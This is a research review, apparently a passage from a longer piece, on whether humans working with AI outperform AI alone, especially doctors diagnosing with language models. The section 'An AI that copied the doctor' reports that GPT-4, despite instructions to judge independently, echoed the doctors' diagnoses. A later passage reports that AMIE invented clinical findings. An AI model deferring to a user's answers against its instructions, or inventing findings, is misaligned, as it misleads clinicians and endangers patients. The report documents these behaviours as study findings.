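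Three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance, with mixed results. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess patients, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model classified the images on which it estimated it would be more accurate than a person, and people classified the rest. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the unedited ones and 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. The average synergy across the three experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

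None of this shows that dividing the work causes better results. Researchers are likely to divide a task when some parts clearly suit people and others suit AI, and such a task might favour collaboration however the work is arranged. The experiments that divided work may also have used better-trained participants or weaker AI. AutoAnalysis examined one feature at a time, so it can't separate these influences.

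Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of their findings may be due to chance. If ten features had no real effect and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be about 40%. A p-value of 0.031 is therefore weak evidence here. Better evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned the same kind of people, with the same AI and the same task, either to divide the work with the AI or to share every case with it.

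### Short sessions without feedback

Participants in these experiments rarely had time to learn how to use the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants a single session, no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. The median number of cases was 30. All the studies took place in laboratories or online, none in a real workplace.

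Someone who classifies 30 images with an AI's help but never learns the correct answers can't find out which kinds of image the AI gets wrong. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answers. Berger and colleagues compared these results with the rest, again using as the benchmark whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

| What participants received | Effect sizes | g against the better party | 95% interval |
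|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, those with feedback tended to show synergy, while those without it showed losses. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers and learn how reliable the AI is. This might be why the 2024 analysis found no overall effect of explanations. AutoAnalysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers, but a team can outperform people alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

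The evidence for the most favorable row is thin. Its interval includes zero, and its 24 effect sizes come from just four papers. No study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked twelve other features one at a time and found that the direction of the result stayed the same, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

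In three datasets that recorded every decision in order, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This learning can bring a human-AI combination up to the AI's level, but to exceed it, people must also learn to recognise when the AI is wrong.

AI assistance can become less useful as people get better at a task with practice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which paid raters checked facts with and without an AI's help. In an early round, raters working alone were 75.1% accurate. After practice, they were 82.7% accurate alone, and the type of AI assistance that had worked best before no longer gave a statistically significant improvement.

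The lack of feedback means the pooled losses may overstate what experienced users would lose. But real workplaces may not offer good feedback either. A doctor may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until months later, if ever, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

Participants often lacked other information too. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could have worked out the best choice. Taking an umbrella because rain was forecast is not a bad decision just because the day turns out dry. To judge that decision, researchers need to have told the participant how the forecast relates to the weather and how each choice would be scored. Of 39 studies that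 reported flawed human decisions with AI help, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

This criticism does not change the measured scores, including those where the combination did worse than the AI. But it weakens the inference that people were biased for or against the AI, because many may have made reasonable guesses about a badly explained task.

### Whether the better party is a fair benchmark

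Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better performer after seeing the results, but an organisation choosing between a person, an AI and a combination may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat the worse of the two by 1.14 standard deviations. It beat a random choice between them by about half a standard deviation, the average of its leads over each (0.64 and 0.30). A combination is therefore a sensible hedge for an organisation that has tested neither, although using the better one alone does better on average once both have been tested.

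Using the higher of the two measured scores as the benchmark also biases the comparison slightly against the human-AI combination. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in a small experiment, and the combination is then compared with that inflated score. The bias matters most when the two are close, so it can't explain much of the loss where the AI was far ahead.

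The benchmark also does not account for the safety reason for human review, which concerns rare disasters more than average accuracy. One referee raised this objection to the first draft of the 2024 analysis in 2023, noting that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system, according to the reports in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The researchers agreed that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, and suggested measures that weight errors by their severity.

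Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and one of the errors does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones. With a human reviewer, there are 70 errors, all ordinary. The AI alone is more accurate, but its errors do as much harm as 149 ordinary ones, compared with 70 for the combination. The pooled results can't show how often this happens, since most of the experiments measured something like overall accuracy. They also don't show that reviewers catch the most harmful errors.

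The draft used the term "weak synergy" for cases where people with AI outperformed people alone. Another referee objected that this test was too easy, and that search engines, word processors and Photoshop would also pass it. Vaccaro and colleagues adopted the referee's alternative term, "augmentation".

Other comparisons can matter more to an institution. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that a hospital or school may only need to know whether a new way of working improves on the existing one, and whether it still does after people have had time to learn. Few studies answer the second question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

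These objections limit how far an organisation can rely on the −0.23 when choosing between arrangements. They matter less in the dispute over whether AI needs people to be accurate, because that dispute is about how the combination compares with the AI alone. In 249 of the 370 results the AI outperformed the human, so comparing the combination with the better of the two meant comparing it with the AI alone.

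### How much the results vary

An average loss of 0.23 is compatible with large gains in many experiments. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between results rather than sampling error. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% are positive. The raw share is close to that estimate. The combination beat the better party in 140 (44%) of the 315 decision results that measured accuracy.

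The same calculation for experiments in which the AI was stronger alone gives about 32%, so synergy was still possible there, although losses were about twice as common. The pooled average is a poor substitute for a hospital or company testing its own staff with its own system.

Selective publication probably affects the two comparisons differently. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the average gains of 0.64 and 0.53 may be too high. Neither analysis found clear signs of this problem for synergy. A preference for publishing successes would hide losses, so it could not explain why average synergy is negative.

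### Older models and automated coding

In the 2024 analysis, average synergy was −0.56 for experiments from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. This might seem to show rapid improvement, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction.

The benefit to people, or augmentation, hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, going from 0.64 to 0.58. Over the same period, the combination's result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. This suggests the later experiments used AI that was weaker relative to the participants, perhaps because the tasks were harder. The upward trend did not continue in AutoAnalysis, whose experiments are mostly newer.

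AutoAnalysis largely answers the complaint that the losses belong to an earlier kind of AI, but not the one that models keep improving. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of its experiments must have used models well behind the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models should outperform people in more tasks. In both meta-analyses, people gained most from AI in tasks where the AI was better than they were, and in the 2024 analysis the AI gained least from people in those tasks.

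The automated coding is another source of uncertainty. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI tools find about 88% to 96% of eligible studies when screening, but sometimes omit outcomes or invent numbers when extracting data. The tests behind those figures probably used older models than AutoAnalysis does. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each of the screening, full-text review and extraction steps, and had a model from another company check 30 at each step too. The model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data.

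These checks are reassuring but small. Although they found no errors in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all papers could still contain errors, and two language models may overlook the same mistakes. But random errors would mostly make the results noisier. Errors would create a false loss only if they consistently favoured the better party over the combination, and the 2024 analysis found the same pattern with human coders. The synergy result also comes from only 54 experiments, so independent researchers could check every one by hand.

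## Doctors diagnosing with advice from AI

Since late 2023, researchers have run trials in which doctors diagnose patients with a language model's help. Two used the same six patient cases and scoring, so their results are easier to compare than those of the pooled experiments. Several of the trials also tested the model alone, which shows whether the doctors added anything.

### The same six cases, with and without a chatbot

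In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose with or without GPT-4, the language model then used in the paid version of ChatGPT. About half of the doctors had finished their training. Each had an hour for up to six written cases, each of which gave a real patient's history, examination findings and test results. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Both groups could consult their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate.

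For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored every part, so the total score reflects the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 did not clearly improve the doctors' scores. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, based on only three attempts at each case. Its estimated lead over the unaided doctors was 16 points, with a wide interval from 2 to 30.

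GPT-4 had some human help even when it worked "alone". A researcher gave it each complete case, with instructions the team had refined in advance. The doctors had to work out for themselves what to ask, and Goh and colleagues suggest this may explain why they got much less out of the same model.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) followed up on this idea a year later with 70 doctors. The trial used detailed instructions to make GPT-4 follow a fixed procedure, without retraining it. The AI analysed the case and offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It then set the doctor's diagnoses beside its own in a table, noting where they agreed and the evidence for and against each one. The doctor could question the AI about any of this before submitting a final answer.

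In one group, 27 doctors read the AI's analysis before giving their own, and they averaged 85%. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers, and they averaged 82%. The average without AI was 75%. The AI alone averaged 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%, close to the median), which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI. Doctors clearly did better with AI than without it. They did not outperform the AI alone, although its score comes from only 30 answers, so there could still be a small difference in either direction.

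The 43 doctors who answered before the AI averaged 75% on their first answers. The same doctors then rose to 82%, but some of that gain may come from taking a second look at the case. A second look cannot explain the gain from 75% to 85%, because the 85% came from different doctors, whom the researchers had assigned at random.

Ordinary access to GPT-4 had failed in the first trial, and Everett and colleagues credit the new procedure for the second trial's success. A better model probably doesn't explain the difference, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the second trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and its participants had more experience with generative AI than those in the first. The procedure probably helped, but measuring how much would require a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use either the procedure or an ordinary chatbot.

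Most of the benefit came in the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would matter most to a patient. When doctors answered first, the AI's advice raised their score on these parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. AI also reduced the number of very poor answers, an improvement only partly reflected in the average score.

### An AI that copied the doctor

Letting the doctor answer first keeps her judgement independent of the AI's. Earlier research on radiologists had found that people who see an AI's answer first tend to stay close to it. In this trial, the AI tended to stay close to the doctor's answer when it was given hers first.

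Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. To check whether it did, the researchers compared doctors' initial diagnoses with the AI's supposedly independent lists in 29 encounters where the AI had not seen the doctor's answers and 29 where it had. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of encounters when it had not seen them and 48% when it had. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

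This was an unplanned check on two of the six cases, but the difference is large. When the AI copies a doctor's diagnosis, she may mistake the agreement for independent support. The AI may also leave out a diagnosis it would otherwise have suggested, and then she loses the main benefit of asking.

The copying may help explain why doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. A simple remedy would be to run the AI on the case in a separate session and show it the doctor's answers only afterwards. The doctor's and the AI's initial judgements would then be independent, which neither version of the trial quite achieved.

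### Newer models on their own

The randomised trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further tests, rather than diagnosis, in five cases. Their median scores were 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Wei Xing, in comments to the Science Media Centre España, suggested that the doctors may have been deferring to GPT-4 without realising it. The similarity between the assisted doctors' score and GPT-4's is weak evidence of that, since doctors who accepted some good suggestions and rejected others could have scored the same.

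A newer model soon scored well above both figures. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons in steps before answering, on the same five cases. It scored 89%, more than twice the score of the doctors using GPT-4. On the six diagnostic cases from the earlier trials it scored 97%, so a doctor could add at most three points. Those six cases are too few to show a statistically clear lead over doctors. No doctor in the study used o1-preview, so the results compare a newer AI alone with doctors using an older one.

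Written cases may overstate a model's ability because someone has already selected the relevant facts. Brodeur and colleagues therefore also used the unedited records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model and two experienced doctors each gave a second opinion at three stages of the visit. Two other doctors rated the opinions without being told the source and could rarely tell whether a person or an AI had written one.

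| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| First examination by a physician | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

(Share of cases in which the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, was on the list.)

The model's lead over the two doctors was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. By admission, its lead over the better doctor had almost disappeared. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients. The study did not test whether a doctor working with o1 would have caught some of those misses.

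The emergency test is also narrower than some headlines implied. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that described it as a test of emergency room decisions. The doctors and the model listed possible diagnoses from a text record and did not manage a patient. Emergency staff often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, whatever the exact diagnosis. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the version in *Science* dropped "Superhuman" from the title.

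### Kidney and heart specialists

Two trials from 2026 tested AI advice on doctors working in or close to their own specialty. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37% of cases, compared with 58% for doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5 and 77% for GPT-5 alone.

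The trial recorded the doctors' answers before they saw the suggestions, which shows how the remaining 20 points were lost. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and stayed wrong in 93. Among 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. So the AI rarely misled these doctors, at least with errors it made naturally, but they rejected about half of the correct suggestions they needed.

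These counts also show that the doctors failed Human Correction, the condition that when they disagree with the AI, they are right more often than wrong. They disagreed with GPT-5 and were wrong 93 times, while only 69 of their initial answers were right, including those where GPT-5 agreed.

The gain over unaided doctors may be larger than it would be in a clinic, because the control group had no other reference sources to consult.

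| Test | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cases, ordinary GPT-4 (median) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 (median) | 34% | 42% | 41% |
| Six cases, customised GPT-4 first (mean) | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Six cases, doctor first (mean) | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 (correct in top three) | 37% | 77% | 58% |

The AI alone scored highest in every row, although the differences in the middle three rows could be due to chance. The rows differ most in how much of the AI's advantage the doctors gained. In the first row they gained 2 of a possible 18 points, and in the third 10 of a possible 12.

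*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, helps general cardiologists assess patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine cardiologists worked from the records of 107 real patients. Each patient received one assessment with AMIE and one without, from different cardiologists. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13% of the assisted ones and 24% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 18% of the assisted assessments and 37% of the unassisted ones. The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment for 47% of patients and the unassisted one for 33%, and rated the rest as ties.

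The researchers, many of whom work for Google, did not have the subspecialists rate AMIE's own assessments against the cardiologists'. The trial is therefore evidence that AMIE helps cardiologists, but not that the two together outperform AMIE alone. It does include a good example of what a doctor can add. AMIE flagged that two measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping disagreed, and it treated one as wrong. The cardiologist could see from the chart that the patient had been treated between the two tests, so both were right. AMIE had not been given the dates. This is a real case of Meehl's broken leg, but a hospital could remove the doctor's advantage here by giving AMIE the dates.

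In another case, AMIE reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in any of the patient's test reports. It withdrew the finding when the cardiologist challenged it. The cardiologists reported that in 6.5% of cases AMIE invented material that was probably clinically important.

### Patients using a chatbot

The person working with the AI may be the patient rather than a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, name the conditions they might have, and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

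Given the full written scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who used ordinary sources, also did better than people using the models, with odds of naming a relevant condition about 1.8 times as high. The models alone did worse at choosing what to do, getting 56.3% right. People using them got fewer than 44.2% right, about the same as the control group.

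In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

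The second loss came after the model replied, when participants failed to list a relevant condition at the end of about half of the conversations in which one had come up. The models offered 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. The conditions that participants listed were correct 39% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

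The experiment used models from 2024, and participants who are reading about an illness may describe it differently from people who have it. A newer model that asked better questions could recover some of the loss. But the 94.9% for "AI alone" depended on scenarios that three doctors had written and that included the relevant facts. A patient at home has no such text, so an AI that replaces the doctor has to get those facts from the patient.

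### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026 JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026). It argues that AI alone will probably outperform physicians using AI at the thinking part of medicine. The physician Vinay Prasad described doctors' online response as fierce, but was surprised that anyone thought the claim impossible.

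Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the telehealth company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The other two are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

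1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
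4. Therefore AI alone is likely to provide better care at these tasks than doctors, with or without AI.

The authors expect AI to be ready to work by itself in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They write that the conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable," as quoted by the medical reference service epocrates.

#### Whether AI is already better at the five tasks

There is strong evidence that AI outperforms doctors on prepared cases. The essay relies on several studies listed by Medical Economics. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated AMIE better than doctors at drawing out the patient's complaint (97% favourable ratings against 50%). OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 16% of the subset they were given. Of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as doctors did,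 at lower cost.

Some of these comparisons handicapped the doctors. Doctors in the Microsoft study could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as any practicing doctor would in a difficult case. In one of the essay's stronger examples, real patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting a dose by known rules is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

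Other results are less favourable to AI. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on five tasks across 29 written cases and found them consistently weakest at listing possible diagnoses. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. Reviews like this include many older models, so they understate what current ones can do. The effect of realism is harder to attribute to older models, because a better model still has to obtain the information it needs.

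Adam Rodman, a senior author of the emergency department study, makes this point about his own results in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026). He says models are very good at integrating information that a doctor has selected, or at collecting information from a patient in conversation, but poor at the rest of a diagnostic investigation, such as examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice or phoning other people who know the case. The emergency records that o1 read contained what nurses and doctors had already learned in these ways.

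#### Whether a doctor makes a better AI worse

The prediction that AI will improve is the least controversial part of the argument. On the five treatment cases, GPT-4 alone scored 42% and o1-preview alone scored 89%. The claim about combining AI with human judgement needs more scrutiny.

The essay's main support is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance on average. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for doctors with AI over AI alone. The essay attributes this to *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of a machine's output that is more accurate than one's own judgement. The 93 kidney cases in which doctors stayed wrong despite a correct AI suggestion fit this explanation, but the doctors may simply have been unable to tell that the suggestion was right.

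So far, doctors with AI have not outperformed the AI alone in any language model trial that tested both. The trials are weaker evidence that adding a doctor is likely to make the AI's results worse. Two of them used the same six cases and nearly the same AI, but doctors with AI scored 16 points below the AI alone in one and between 2 and 5 points below it in the other. The size of the loss may therefore depend on the procedure or the doctors' experience.

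The premise is also about doctors who decide every case after seeing the AI's answer. A hospital could instead let the AI handle some cases and send others to doctors, as some mammography programmes do. The average from the meta-analysis is weak evidence of how well dividing cases this way works.

This evidence does not show that doctors will make future models' diagnoses more accurate. A doctor who only brings the combined score back to the AI's level has taken time without improving the diagnosis. Accuracy justifies her role only if she has facts that the AI lacks, such as the treatment given between the two heart tests, and a record of recognising when those facts matter.

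#### Whether the five tasks amount to care

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the conclusion on different grounds. In the same week as the essay, it released a framework that lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as doctors' lasting responsibilities. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026)).

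This reply has some force against the inference from five tasks to "the best medical care". A patient may need someone to explain a frightening diagnosis, notice that she has not understood, or persuade her to accept treatment. The essay accepts that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people. But Whyte's argument gives no reason to think that a doctor makes a diagnosis more accurate, and a hospital could have an AI make the diagnosis while a doctor or nurse looked after the patient. The AMA represents doctors, so it too has an interest in the answer.

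### The Kenyan clinics

Nearly all of these studies graded answers, and a better answer may not make a patient healthier. Ranji raises this objection to the JAMA essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points to decades of efforts to improve hospitals, in which staff often improved on measures such as following a guideline but patients did no better. He cites a large trial in Kenya as an example.

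*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with an AI assistant built on GPT-4o and 51 to work as usual. The assistant read the notes as an officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Officers were free to ignore it.

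An expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. Officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and their notes and treatment plans showed similar improvements. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The University of Birmingham announced the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which is accurate but leaves out the main result.

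The raw failure rate was slightly lower for the officers without AI, but the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains possible. The trial also found a small saving, since spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient and the AI cost 4 cents.

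Ranji's point holds despite this uncertainty. The odds of a good treatment plan improved by 70%, but patients' outcomes did not change by a comparable amount. Most primary care patients recover anyway, and many who don't are affected by things that happen outside the clinic.

The trial is weaker evidence against the claim that AI alone would be better, because no group of patients had AI alone. Some of its results even fit the essay's argument. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel judged their response to it unjustified in 716. A supporter of autonomous AI could blame the officers for this, but the AI had only the notes they typed after questioning and examining the patient, so without an officer it would have had no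 information.

A trial in ordinary primary care that compared patients' health under AI alone and under doctors with AI would have to be far larger than this one. There were only 33 hospitalisations and deaths among the 9,691 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

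## How human review of AI output helps or harms

A doctor who makes the final decision on an AI's diagnosis can correct the AI's mistakes or introduce her own. To correct a wrong diagnosis, she has to notice that it may be wrong, decide that it is, and find the right one. She introduces a mistake if she becomes suspicious of a correct diagnosis and rejects it.

Suppose a reviewer notices 80% of an AI's errors, rejects three quarters of those, and replaces five sixths of the rejected answers with the right one. She fixes 50% of the errors overall. If she also suspects 20% of the AI's right answers and rejects a quarter of those, she spoils 5% of the right answers. On yes-or-no questions, she doesn't have to search for a replacement, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one.

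### The break-even rule

Whether this reviewer helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let e be the AI's error rate, f the share of its errors that she fixes, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Review raises accuracy when

e × f > (1 − e) × s

The left side is the share of all cases that she fixes, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

| AI's error rate | Fixed (f = 50%) | Spoiled (s = 5%) | Change in accuracy |
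|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 4 points | +6 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 4.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 4.75 points | −2.25 points |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 4.95 points | −4.45 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Her corrections and her mistakes cancel out when the AI's error rate is s / (f + s), where f is the share of errors she fixes and s is the share of right answers she spoils. Here that rate is 9.1%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who fixes half the errors improves accuracy only if she spoils fewer than about one right answer in 200.

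The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions had similar rates to this invented reviewer. They were right in 42% of the cases that the AI got wrong, and wrong in 5.5% of the cases that it got right. Their break-even point was therefore about 12%, and because the AI was wrong 27% of the time, they improved on its results. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected far more of the AI's errors (66%) but turned 20% of its right answers into wrong ones. Their break-even point was 23%, slightly above the AI's error rate of 20%, so they made its results worse. When reviewers never abandon an answer they share with the AI, the rule is equivalent to the Human Correction condition.

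These break-even points would apply to a better AI only if f and s stayed the same, which is unlikely. A better AI may make subtler errors, which would lower f, but reviewers may learn to trust it, which would lower s. A hospital can calculate both rates from past cases if it has recorded the AI's answer, the final answer and the correct answer. It would have to recalculate them whenever it changed the model.

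### When review pays although accuracy falls

The rule counts every error equally. If some errors do more harm than others, review reduces total harm when

e × f × (average harm of the errors fixed) > (1 − e) × s × (average harm of the errors introduced)

Human review can reduce harm even when it lowers accuracy. For example, an AI that approves or blocks prescriptions might make 100 errors in 2,000 decisions, all of them approvals of dangerous prescriptions. A pharmacist reviewing those decisions might correct 50 of the errors but also block 95 safe prescriptions that the AI had approved. Errors would rise from 100 to 145, and accuracy would fall from 95% to 92.75%. But if a dangerous approval does ten times as much harm as a needless block, total harm would fall from 1,000 units to 595, counting each needless block as one unit.

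At this error rate, review reduces harm if the errors it fixes are on average more than 1.9 times as harmful as the errors it introduces. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the errors fixed would have to be more than 9.9 times as harmful. The pharmacist prevents 405 units of harm over 2,000 prescriptions, so for review to be worthwhile, the value of her time on each check must be less than about a fifth of the harm of a needless block.

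This argument for review fails if the reviewers' own mistakes are dangerous. An organisation that keeps reviewers for safety therefore needs to know what kinds of errors they catch and introduce, as well as how many.

### Accepting wrong answers

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's error that one would otherwise have caught or avoided. It lowers f. A trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

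Doctors who received error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval, 8 to 20). Since only three of the six cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The doctors did not have to use ChatGPT, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

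The trial shows that training did not protect doctors from bad advice, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from automation bias, because no group worked without ChatGPT. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis on her own would also score lower with wrong advice than with right advice, because the right advice would have corrected her mistake. In the kidney trial, by contrast, bad suggestions almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Those doctors had already committed to an answer, and the AI's errors occurred naturally.

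Experiments that include a group without AI leave little doubt that wrong AI answers can mislead people. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with equal confidence in both cases.

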